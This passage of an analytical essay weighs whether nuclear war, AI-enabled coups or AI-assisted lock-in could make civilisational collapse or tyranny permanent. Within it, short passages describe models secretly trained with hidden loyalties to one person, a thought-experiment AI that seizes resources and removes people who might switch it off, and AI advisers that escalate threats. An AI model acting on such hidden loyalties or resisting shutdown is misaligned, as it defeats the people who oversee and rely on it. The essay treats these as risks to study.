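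Nobody has shown that the 6 per cent applies to such a war, which would involve larger explosions and different cities. One critic of *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an analysis on an online forum, argues that it is realistic only if firestorms are unlikely in a large future war, an assumption the critic considers too optimistic.

A third modelling study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), helps explain how both groups could be right about the fires they describe. If a city burns 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot stays low and the global climate doesn't change. If it burns 16 grams, and 100 cities burn as fiercely as past great urban firestorms, soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface. Even then, the soot blocks sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

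The most important assumption is therefore that modern cities contain enough fuel, packed closely enough, to create firestorms that push soot too high for rain to wash it out. At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies independently reviewed the science. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), concluded that researchers know too little about what would burn in a city, how the fire would spread and how high the smoke would rise. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed.

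The review didn't settle the dispute. The committee ran no simulations and didn't estimate the outcome of any particular war, because the uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the famine. It called for different research teams to simulate the same wars and compare the results. The largest war it proposed has 2,000 warheads, less than half of the 4,400 in the Rutgers study, partly because the National Academies assumed that countries would hold back half of their stockpiles. If each warhead produced as much soot as in the Rutgers study, the 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes.

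According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisation wants researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". That is sensible when planning for a likely war, but the chance of permanent loss depends mainly on the extreme cases.

### Who would survive

Even in the worst case in the table, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year, out of the 2010 population of 6.7 billion that the Rutgers estimates use. If all 360 million deaths from the explosions came from that group, about a billion people would remain. The true number could be much lower, because the estimates leave out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

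Harvests would shrink most at high northern latitudes, where most nuclear-armed states are. Australia did better than any other country in the simulations, and most of its people could still eat even if 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. Without trade, it would get almost half of its calories from wheat, and its wheat harvest would fall only slightly or even grow. New Zealand also suffered less than most. The two countries have about 32 million people, 400 times the 80,000 survivors below which Rodriguez suspects extinction becomes more likely than not.

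This refuge is uncertain because the crop model doesn't allow for killing frosts or a shortage of pollinating insects, and hungry refugees would arrive from Asia. The largest war in the table also includes no attack on Australia, an American ally that could well become a target. But even if disaster struck Australia, some people on Pacific islands and along tropical coasts could live through the cold.

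Many survivors could fish. The ocean cools more slowly than the land, so catches would fall less than harvests. Wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories, but that is enough to feed more than 30 million people. Half that catch could still feed about 17 million, if survivors had boats and could keep them working.

Some other foods need little sunlight. People can grow mushrooms on dead wood and feed insects on waste, while factories can make protein from methane-eating bacteria and sugar from wood. Seaweed needs some light but tolerates cold water. The Rutgers team left these foods out of its estimates. It thought they could save lives if production was already under way, but that switching to them by the second year would be hard. The factory methods might feed a country that still had industry, and the simpler ones could help people who had lost it.

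The cold would be worst in the first few years and largely pass within about a decade, although the oceans may take longer to warm. Ozone loss would also let through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) projects much more sunburn in the worst years, especially among people with light skin, and more deaths from skin cancer. The added ultraviolet light would make outdoor work more dangerous but is very unlikely to wipe out whole communities.

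### From mass death to permanent collapse

The death of most people, the loss of industry and a failure to rebuild are separate outcomes, and each needs more to go wrong than the one before. Five billion people might starve if large amounts of soot rose into the stratosphere and countries stopped sharing food. Even then, Australia and New Zealand could keep their power stations and steelworks running.

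Industry would disappear everywhere only if these less affected countries failed too. They depend on imported machines, medicines and fuel, and could not make computer chips on their own. But a country that fell back to 1950s technology would still be industrial, and it could teach the rest of the world once the climate recovered.

If industry did disappear everywhere, nuclear winter could not permanently stop people from rebuilding it, because the winter would end. Bombs would also not destroy the coal still in the ground. The chance that a collapse caused by nuclear war would be permanent is probably somewhere in the middle of the 1 to 30 per cent range for collapses in general, because the war would destroy more equipment than a pandemic and global warming would resume once the soot had gone.

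Suppose a war between the United States and Russia has a 50 per cent chance of ending industry everywhere if a lot of soot rises, and a 5 per cent chance if little does. If one such collapse in ten is permanent, the chance that the war leads to unrecoverable collapse is 5 per cent with heavy soot and 0.5 per cent with light soot, or 2.75 per cent if the two are equally likely. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the dispute about firestorms could change *q*, the chance of no recovery, by a factor of ten.

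### The case that nuclear war is existential after all

RAND has also published a gloomier report for the American government, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, in which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction". Someone who agrees with them could argue that estimates of survival assume one war, one kind of weapon and a roughly accurate climate model.

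A government facing destruction might also release a biological weapon. People weakened by hunger would be less able to resist disease, and refugees could carry it to the countries that still had food. An island that turned ships away, the usual defence against disease, would also lose the fuel and spare parts they carried, which would make the famine worse. Rodriguez's most severe case involves a combination like this.

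More wars could follow. If countries held back half of their warheads, as the National Academies assume, the survivors of the first war would still have thousands of them. States that still had armies might fight over the last good farmland, and fires from those wars could cause another nuclear winter before people had refilled their food stores.

The models may also be wrong in ways that matter more than any of this, because such an error would affect every group of survivors at once. The National Academies note that changes in snow and ice could trigger "long-lasting ice age conditions", because white surfaces cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Predictions about the oceans rely on a single model of the Earth, and the review left out radioactive fallout.

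This argument is strong enough to rule out confident claims that nuclear war could never be existential. But the estimates could also be too pessimistic. The soot might not rise, fewer weapons might explode, and people might find food that the models leave out. Further wars would become harder to fight as armies ran out of fuel and warheads deteriorated without industry to maintain them. A biological weapon would still have to reach remote communities, as it would in peacetime.

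Even an ice age would probably not cause human extinction. The world was about 5°C colder 20,000 years ago, and people survived without farms or metal tools. A new ice age might prevent farming across much of the north, but it would have to prevent farming nearly everywhere to stop civilisation from recovering. If it did so for 100,000 years, a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would add up to about 11 per cent. That would increase *q* substantially, but the National Academies list this case only as a possibility, and nobody has shown it to be likely.

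### What AI changes

Present AI would mainly affect whether a nuclear war starts. It has little influence on the number of warheads countries own, and none on how a city burns or how long soot stays in the stratosphere. According to Willis and colleagues, published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent, so nobody has a reliable baseline for measuring AI's effect.

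Suppose the chance of a war between the United States and Russia in the next decade is 2 per cent, another invented number. With the *q* of 2.75 per cent from before, the chance of unrecoverable collapse from such a war is about 1 in 1,800. If false warnings and bad advice from AI raised the chance of war to 3 per cent, the chance of unrecoverable collapse would rise to about 1 in 1,200. In either case, humanity would avoid permanent collapse after about 97 of every 100 such wars.

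AI could also affect how large a war becomes. A regional war with 100 warheads has a very low *q*, because many large countries would keep their industry and most of their people. If leaders relied on AI advisers that answered threats with bigger threats, as the models in Payne's games usually did, more small wars might draw in the United States and Russia, and the average *q* would rise.

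## Whether authoritarian rule could become permanent

Nuclear winters and most epidemics end, and the survivors can then start to rebuild. But an authoritarian government can obstruct recovery for as long as it holds power, by arresting anyone who tries to change it. Tyranny could therefore be the lasting mechanism that a high *q* requires, even without killing many people.

Grey and Segerie class surveillance that gives rulers control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which humanity would generally recover. They call a totalitarian regime existential only if it is stable and nobody can remove it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls a worldwide regime of this kind an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", Toby Ord's term, and adds that a perpetual one might be even worse than extinction. Existing AI clearly helps with surveillance, but it is much less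 clear that it could keep a regime in power forever.

### Lock-in and long rule

A regime can last for decades without being locked in, because the people living under it may be able to change it but have been unlucky or lacked a good opportunity. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for about seventy years and then lost power within a few years. A regime could also be locked in from its first day, if every later attempt to remove it were bound to fail.

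Some researchers prefer a looser definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The two definitions can give different answers for a single country. Its citizens might be unable to remove their government while a foreign army still could. The country's citizens would be locked in, but humanity as a whole would not. An existential catastrophe would therefore require a regime that controlled the whole world, or at least the parts that determine its future.

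It also matters whether "permanent" describes a particular regime or autocracy in general. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), a study of dictatorships since the Second World War, defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. By this definition, Iran had one regime under two shahs from 1925 to 1979 and another under the clerics who overthrew the monarchy. The monarchy was not permanent, but Iranians went straight from one autocracy to the next.

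Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use a lower threshold for a change of regime. They divide the shahs' rule into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, they count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy. Any figure for how long dictatorships last depends on choices like these. Humanity's long-term prospects depend on whether people ever regain the power to choose their government, and a long series of short dictatorships could prevent this as effectively as one long one.

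### The arithmetic of permanence

The 280 autocratic regimes had a median life of 14 years. In an average year, about 2 per cent of the monarchies and about 13 per cent of the military regimes fell. If a regime has the same chance *r* of falling every year, its chance of surviving for *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the regime's yearly risk of ending, *r*, is 2 per cent, it has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.98^1000, or about 2 in a billion. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about 7 in 10 million, nearly 30,000 times lower.

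A million years is an arbitrary cutoff. A regime is permanent in the plain sense if it is still in power when humanity dies out. The earlier estimate of natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, gives the chance of that.

chance that the regime never falls = 1 ÷ (1 + 870,000 × *r*)

| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|---|---|
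| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | practically zero | 1 in 110,000 |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 2 in a billion | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.2% | 350 years | 14% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.02% | 3,500 years | 82% | 1 in 175 |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 62% |

The fourth row shows that a regime could be very durable without being permanent. If a dictator used AI to cut the regime's yearly risk of collapse from 2 to 0.02 per cent, it would probably last for thousands of years. That would be appalling for perhaps a hundred generations, but humanity would almost certainly outlive the regime.

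More than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so unbroken runs of autocracy last longer than single regimes, with a median of 28 years on one common measure. If runs end at a constant rate, the chance of one lasting 1,000 years is still only about 2 in 100 billion.

In reality, a regime's risk of falling is not constant. If its yearly chance of falling started at 2 per cent and halved every 50 years, as its rulers got better at holding power, it would have a 23 per cent chance of never falling, even if humanity never went extinct. Risk can also rise suddenly, so a quiet century is poor evidence that a regime will survive the next one. Djuve and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, compared with 1 to 5 per cent a year between 1880 and the First World War. Japan's Tokugawa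 regime, which they date from 1615, lasted some 250 years and then collapsed soon after foreign warships arrived.

Someone who worries about lock-in can accept all of this and still object to using the historical average. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new regime has found a way to cut its yearly risk of ending to 1 in 10 million, and a 99 per cent chance that it is an ordinary regime with a yearly risk of 2 per cent. Its chance of lasting a million years is then about 0.9 per cent, almost all of it from the first possibility. The record of past dictatorships can't rule out such a method, since none of them had modern AI, but it does show what the method would have to overcome.

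### How autocracies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he noted that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and asked whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were "inherent or accidental". If they were accidental, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

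Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of authoritarian rule, because the regime usually survives its founder but the next leaders are less ruthless. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In the data of Djuve and colleagues, which cover more than 1,900 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016, a leader's natural death is the rarest cause of breakdown, which is consistent with Caplan's view that the regime usually survives. Geddes and colleagues likewise found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime.

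Present AI could help an ageing dictator choose an heir by searching everything each candidate had written or said for signs of doubt. Caplan imagined genetic tests for the same purpose. Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes his suggestion that a regime might use them to defend itself, since political views are partly heritable. Either method would have to predict how somebody will rule decades later. Ambitious people who knew that AI was screening their messages would also learn to write messages that passed. Present AI cannot keep a dictator alive, so the regime would have to choose an heir again every generation.

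Splits within the ruling group are a more frequent danger. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes most often ended in coups, by soldiers or by others close to power. The next most common way was change directed by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. AI can monitor officers and ministers as easily as citizens, which makes plotting harder. But somebody has to run the monitoring, and that person is in the best position to plot. The soldiers who guard the rulers are also still human and can change sides.

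Dictators have good reason to try any tool that might help them keep power. Of those who ruled personally, without a strong party or army to restrain them, 69 per cent were exiled, imprisoned or killed straight after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler facing those odds is unlikely to step down voluntarily. This matters because fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes. If AI made peaceful exits rarer, the regimes that did fall might more often give way to new dictatorships.

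Existing AI probably helps a regime most against popular revolt. Protesters have to find one another and agree on a time and place. Secret police once needed many informers to overhear them, but a language model can read millions of messages a day. Yet revolts usually succeed when people inside the regime stop defending it, and a model that identifies every protester cannot make soldiers fire on them. In Tunisia in 2011, the president fled after weeks of protest, and military and civilian leaders who had supported him then helped move the country towards democracy.

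Economic failure can start a revolt without any secret planning. Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow or negative growth made regimes more likely to break down, and that poverty was linked especially closely to uprisings. In a sudden crisis, censors can't hide empty shops, so each discontented person can infer that many others are discontented too. If AI made a dictatorship richer, it might also make it more secure, because the ruler could pay for more police and buy more loyalty. But no existing AI system can eliminate recessions, and most countries depend on foreign suppliers for the chips that AI runs on.

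War has removed some of the worst regimes, including Hitler's. It ended regimes most often during the Napoleonic Wars and in the mid-twentieth century, and has ended far fewer since. AI could strengthen a dictator's army, but the dictator's enemies can use AI too, so the advantage depends on who has better technology and more of it. Nuclear weapons already protect some autocracies from invasion more effectively than any existing AI could.

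The last cause is a change in what the rulers believe. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev", who were not cruel enough to keep power. He argues that Stalin in the same position would have murdered a few million people and survived. Nobody can test that claim, and it neglects the Soviet economy, which was failing before Gorbachev took over. But Gorbachev's unwillingness to use mass violence surely hastened the collapse.

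Rival countries made such changes of heart more likely. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state falls behind unless it lets future leaders learn from the outside world, where they also discover that other people live better. AI might ease this dilemma, because a closed country could get technical advice from a model instead of sending students abroad. The regime would have to filter the model carefully, since its training data would include arguments against dictatorship. With enough filtering, a government could give every child a knowledgeable AI tutor that never mentioned those arguments. Its leaders would still need accurate information about the world to govern.

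AI could make a dictatorship last longer by solving only some of these problems, but it would have to solve all of them to make one permanent. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, split equally among five independent causes. Removing one cause raises the regime's half-life from 34 years to about 43. Removing four raises it to about 170 years and leaves less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A regime would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if nearly everything that has ever brought down a government were removed.

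### How a small group could seize power

Before a regime can become permanent, it has to take power. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought discussed *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A general needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a president who wants to cancel elections needs officials who will go along. Any of them can refuse, and many coups have failed because enough of them did.

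AI that could do these people's work would remove their power to refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, and the hidden loyalty would spread to every ministry and army that used them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for hidden loyalties and making sure no single person controls the most powerful ones.

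Their main concern is AI that rivals the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power. Existing models have reached that level in some kinds of programming, but they can't replace an army. Armed robots are too few and depend too heavily on human mechanics to hold a capital city against its garrison. A coup with present AI would still need willing soldiers, though perhaps fewer officials, since models can already do much of a government's paperwork. Hidden loyalties may be the most realistic of the three dangers today, because governments are starting to rely on models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

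Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. They would then face the same threats as any other new dictatorship, including the danger that another group would use the same methods against them.

### What it would take to keep a goal fixed

The best-known case that permanent rule is possible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, the physicist Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. The three argue that AGI would make it technically possible to record a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They don't argue that this would be desirable or inevitable.

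Human institutions change because people die, and their successors never want exactly the same things. An institution staffed by AGI could avoid this because software doesn't have to die. It could keep many copies of its founding goals and of the systems that carry them out, compare the copies regularly and repair any that had changed. If a problem called for new thinking, it could ask an unaltered copy of an early system what the founders would have wanted. Copies on several continents would survive a local disaster. If the leading powers had agreed to create the institution and let it defend itself, no army could overthrow it.

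The rulers' AI agents would solve the problem of succession because they never age, and would prevent coups and revolts by replacing human soldiers and workers. A single world authority would also have no foreign enemies. The remaining threats would be rare natural disasters, errors that affect every copy of the agents at once, and perhaps visitors from other planets. A yearly risk of collapse of 7 in 10 million then no longer looks absurd.

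Most of the steps need AI that does not yet exist.

| Step in the argument | What existing technology can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Store the goals without error | Keep many copies of digital files and correct errors in them | Little, as long as someone maintains the equipment |
| Apply the goals to new situations | Apply written rules to large numbers of familiar cases | Reliable judgement in cases that the founders never imagined |
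| Prevent drift | Restore a model to an earlier version | Proof that the earlier version was faithful, and a way for it to learn without changing |
| Enforce the goals | Watch people and flag suspected opponents | AI and robots that can replace police, soldiers and officials |
| Survive without human help | Run for short periods without supervision | Robots that can mine, build chips and repair power stations |
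| Defeat every rival | Assist armies and hackers | A lasting worldwide advantage, or an agreement among the great powers |

The first step has been easy for decades, but it matters least. Many constitutions and holy books have survived for centuries in nearly perfect copies while the people who revered them changed their minds about what the words required. The argument depends on a competent agent that will act on the text faithfully forever. Today's models sometimes do things in testing that their developers never intended, so a dictator could not safely rely on them to carry out a plan for a thousand years.

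Even if a government ran today's models on every phone and camera in the country, it would still rely on people to make arrests, repair the cameras and grow the food, and those people could refuse.

### Doubts that anyone could lock in values

Some people doubt that values could stay fixed for so long, even with far better AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that complex systems, from software to organisations, grow rigid as they accumulate adjustments to old conditions, until replacing them is easier than repairing them. On this view, an institution that could never rethink its aims would gradually lose its ability to govern. Values might also change through evolution. If parts of a civilisation can reproduce and compete, those that care most about spreading will eventually outnumber those that hold to the founders' values.

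*AGI and Lock-in* replies that a single world institution could prevent this kind of competition and could restore its systems from fresh copies as they grew rigid. This deals fairly well with evolution, because nothing could outcompete an institution that controlled all the resources. It deals less well with rigidity, because a copy from the regime's first year would know nothing about its five-thousandth year, and what the copy had to learn before it could govern might change how it understood its goals.

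Decisions based on a text can also change while its wording stays the same. The First Amendment to the American constitution has protected "the freedom of speech" since 1791, but the courts now apply it to broadcasting, advertising and video games, which its drafters never considered. A world government with a founding text would face far stranger questions over a million years. An AI that understood the founders perfectly might still find that they had no view, or that two of their principles conflicted.

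A more hopeful reason to doubt that authoritarian rule would be permanent is that reflection tends to improve people's values, so rulers who think for long enough will eventually stop wanting to be tyrants. The later Soviet leaders are some evidence for this. But many rulers have thought hard about politics without becoming kinder, and the founders of a locked-in regime could prevent their machines from revising its values.

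These doubts make it harder to believe that anyone could preserve one precise ideology for ever. They are less reassuring about tyranny in general, because a regime can change its doctrines completely and still never let its subjects choose. Fixed values would make a permanent dictatorship easier to run, but it needs only rulers, human or artificial, who never share power and who defeat every challenge to it.

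### Whether rival states would prevent it

In a world of many countries, one permanent dictatorship would not be an existential catastrophe. Other countries could defeat it, take in people who escape from it or show its subjects a better way to live. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a global totalitarian regime would have no rival able to overthrow it and no freer society to serve as an example to its subjects. Such a regime could last longer and be more oppressive than any in history.

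Caplan drew the same conclusion and gave numbers. In a chapter excerpted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much protection he expects from rival states.

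One reader of his 2005 post, Herb Kahler, replied that a well-designed world federation would be safer than it sounds, because dictators often justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy and a world government would have none. Another reader asked what would stop politicians from ignoring the federation's constitution, as many have ignored national ones. The second reader's argument is stronger on permanence, because the lack of an enemy might make a world dictatorship less likely to arise but would not help people remove one.

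Rival states are a strong reason to doubt that present AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. Several powers have capable models, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, so no government has a monopoly on them. A regime that wanted to rule the world would have to conquer or absorb countries with nuclear weapons and AI of their own, and nothing existing models can do makes that look feasible.

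The protection would be weaker if every major power became a dictatorship. They could sell one another surveillance tools, return one another's refugees and agree to keep outside ideas out. Even then, all of them would have to last. If three such powers each had a 2 per cent yearly chance of falling, independently of the others, the chance of all three surviving for 34 years would be 1 in 8. Cooperation might help them stay in power, but it could also bring them down together. The revolutions of 1848 spread because people in one country saw a neighbouring government fall.

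### Lasting until stronger AI arrives

A dictatorship established with today's AI could become permanent if it survives until developers build something like the AGI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and can then use that AGI to keep itself in power. A regime with a 2 per cent yearly risk of falling has an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 67 per cent chance of lasting twenty. A military regime with a 13 per cent yearly risk still has about a 25 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

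This makes *q* much larger. Suppose that AGI arrives ten years after the coup, and that a regime still in power then has a 30 per cent chance of using it to lock in its rule over the world. The chance that the coup leads to permanent tyranny is then 0.82 × 0.3, or about 25 per cent, compared with 1 in 17,000 for a regime that has to survive by ordinary means. The 30 per cent is invented and may be far too high, because the regime would have to get AGI before its rivals or take it from them, keep the system under control, and then defeat or absorb every other major power. But even if the figure were 1 per cent, permanent tyranny would be more than a hundred times as likely as without AGI.

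This argument is hard to dismiss as advice about the real world. AI is still improving quickly, and whoever governs the leading countries over the next decade may decide how the next generation of systems is used. That is a good reason to worry about a coup today, even one that looks reversible. But the argument does not show that present AI could make tyranny permanent, because it relies on stronger AI to make the regime unremovable. If AI stopped improving in December 2026, the dictator would never get that stronger AI. A coup today would be an existential risk factor, dangerous because of what might follow it.

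The assumption that AI will not improve further becomes strange over very long periods. A regime that lasted 1,000 years would have time to build better AI, and so would its rivals. To keep AI at its present level for that long, somebody would have to stop every laboratory in the world from improving it. An authority able to do that would already have much of the power that a permanent dictatorship needs.

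## Recoverable disasters that make permanent loss more likely

A dictatorship that would otherwise fall within a few decades could still do permanent harm if it was in power when stronger AI arrived. Wars, pandemics and economic crises could also leave the world less able to handle later threats. Toby Ord calls such dangers existential risk factors. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* uses the opposite term, "security factor," for anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely.

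### Measuring a risk factor

In *#72*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord explains how to measure a risk factor. His example is a button that would guarantee no war between great powers for the next hundred years. The size of great-power war as a risk factor is how much pressing the button would reduce total existential risk.

size of a risk factor = total existential risk with it − total existential risk without it

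Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6 and guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of it, or 1 in 60. That tenth includes harm from the threat of war, such as arms races, as well as from the fighting. He attributes far less risk to asteroids, so a diplomat who eases tension between China and the United States may do more for humanity's future than an astronomer who looks for asteroids.

The sizes of different factors don't have to add up to the total, because factors overlap. Suppose one catastrophe accounts for 1 percentage point of risk and requires both a war and a breakdown of arms control. Preventing either would remove that percentage point, so each factor has a size of 1 point, but preventing both would still remove only 1 point.

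A risk factor matters most when it affects a large risk. Ord gives the example of a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make some other disaster ten times as likely. If the other disaster is extinction from a natural pandemic, which he puts at 1 in 10,000, the added risk is 0.05 × 9 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 22,000. But if ordinary warming strained governments enough to raise a 10 per cent risk by a tenth, it would add one percentage point. He roughly guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor, compared with 0.1 per cent as a direct existential risk.

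### A war that humanity survives

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. That range may be too high for extinction alone, because *how bad could a war get* finds no strong technological reason to think that a war could kill everyone.

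Suppose a great-power war has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that existential risk over the rest of the century is 10 per cent if there is no war, and 12 per cent if humanity survives one. These numbers are invented.

existential risk if the war happens = 0.003 + 0.997 × 0.12 ≈ 12.3%

The war then adds about 2.3 percentage points, about 2 of which come from what happens afterwards. If the chance of war is one in three, war contributes about 0.75 points as a risk factor, while its direct chance of causing extinction contributes only 0.1. The indirect harm would outweigh the direct harm even if a war that humanity survived raised later risk only from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

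Much of that later risk may come from technology that does not exist yet. Ord attributes 10 percentage points of his 1 in 6 estimate, or about 60 per cent of it, to AI more intelligent than humanity. If AI stopped advancing and the later risk in the example fell by the same proportion, that risk would be 4 per cent without a war. A war that raised it by a fifth, as before, would add about 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.3.

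### What a disaster could leave behind

Distrust between states is the best-documented way that conflict increases other dangers. The number of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories killed dozens of people.

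More recent disputes have also disrupted cooperation on unrelated problems. 80,000 Hours notes that China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest over Taiwan. In the same year, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments that expect a war may also rush new technology into use before it is safe, because they fear a rival will use it first.

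A disaster can also change who holds power. During a deadly pandemic, most people might accept a system that used phone records to trace every infected person's contacts. Afterwards, the government could use the same system to trace its opponents, and present AI would make it cheap to keep running. Even a government that later fell might first make decisions about weapons or AI that nobody could undo.

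Ord thinks climate change could increase other risks mainly by using up countries' capacity to solve problems and their willingness to cooperate. Even a well-meaning government that was feeding refugees and rebuilding ports would have fewer experts available to inspect laboratories.

### When a disaster serves as a warning

Disasters and near-disasters can also make people safer. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev found that exchanging messages was dangerously slow, so they later set up a direct line between their governments. The crisis had exposed a specific fault that both sides wanted to fix and could fix cheaply.

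Warnings don't always have this effect. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus escaped again two weeks later. People can also learn the wrong lesson. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Japan developed biological weapons before the Second World War because of a treaty against them, reasoning that weapons other countries wanted to ban must be especially useful. The atomic bomb frightened the world, but it also persuaded governments to spend heavily on military science.

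A survivable disaster can raise or lower the total risk of permanent loss, depending on how likely people are to learn from it. Suppose the later risk is 10 per cent without the disaster, 12 per cent if it leaves countries hostile and distracted, and 7 per cent if it shocks them into cooperating. With a 30 per cent chance of cooperation, the average is 10.5 per cent, so the disaster raises the risk. With a 40 per cent chance, the two effects cancel out. Cooperation seems most likely after a small disaster with an obvious cause, because the institutions that have to learn from it are still working. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a very clear warning, but it might leave few governments able to act on it.

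### Many small harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways that AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In a familiar thought experiment, a system told to make as many paper clips as possible seizes the world's resources and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, less severe harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which society never recovers.

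Her scenario for the second hypothesis is set in 2035, when AI runs much of daily life. Propagandists use forged videos that are almost impossible to tell from real ones to sway elections. Criminals attack power grids using hijacked household devices such as smart refrigerators. Small private laboratories design more dangerous pathogens, while trading algorithms amplify financial panics. Governments respond to insecurity with mass surveillance, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

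This hypothesis is hard to test because almost any bad news seems to support it. Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical threshold lies. She calls for researchers to model how the harms reinforce one another, check those models against history and controlled experiments, and identify early signs that a society can no longer contain its problems. There would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis if the damage from similar shocks took longer and longer to repair, or if failures in one industry increasingly spread to others. A rise in AI-assisted scams and power cuts would not be enough, since a society can suffer more incidents while getting better at handling them.

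This route to existential catastrophe requires less AI capability than any other. Existing models can already forge videos, help hackers and analyse surveillance data, and Kasirzadeh's 2035 differs from 2026 mostly in how widely AI is used. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is weaker. Forged videos, trading algorithms and surveillance all need electricity and computers, so they would stop working when industry did. An engineered pathogen might persist, but otherwise survivors would face the same obstacles as after any other collapse, and *q* would stay within the earlier range of 1 to 30 per cent. Before the collapse, people could still disconnect power grids from the internet, restrict automated trading or vote out a government that spied on them.

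### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that could happen while the economy is booming. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which has limited how much it can harm them.

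AI that did these jobs better and more cheaply would remove that dependence. Firms and governments that insisted on employing people would lose to competitors that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

If machines took most of the jobs, taxing their owners to give everyone an income might make matters worse, because people who depended on the government for money would have less power over it than people whose taxes paid for it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

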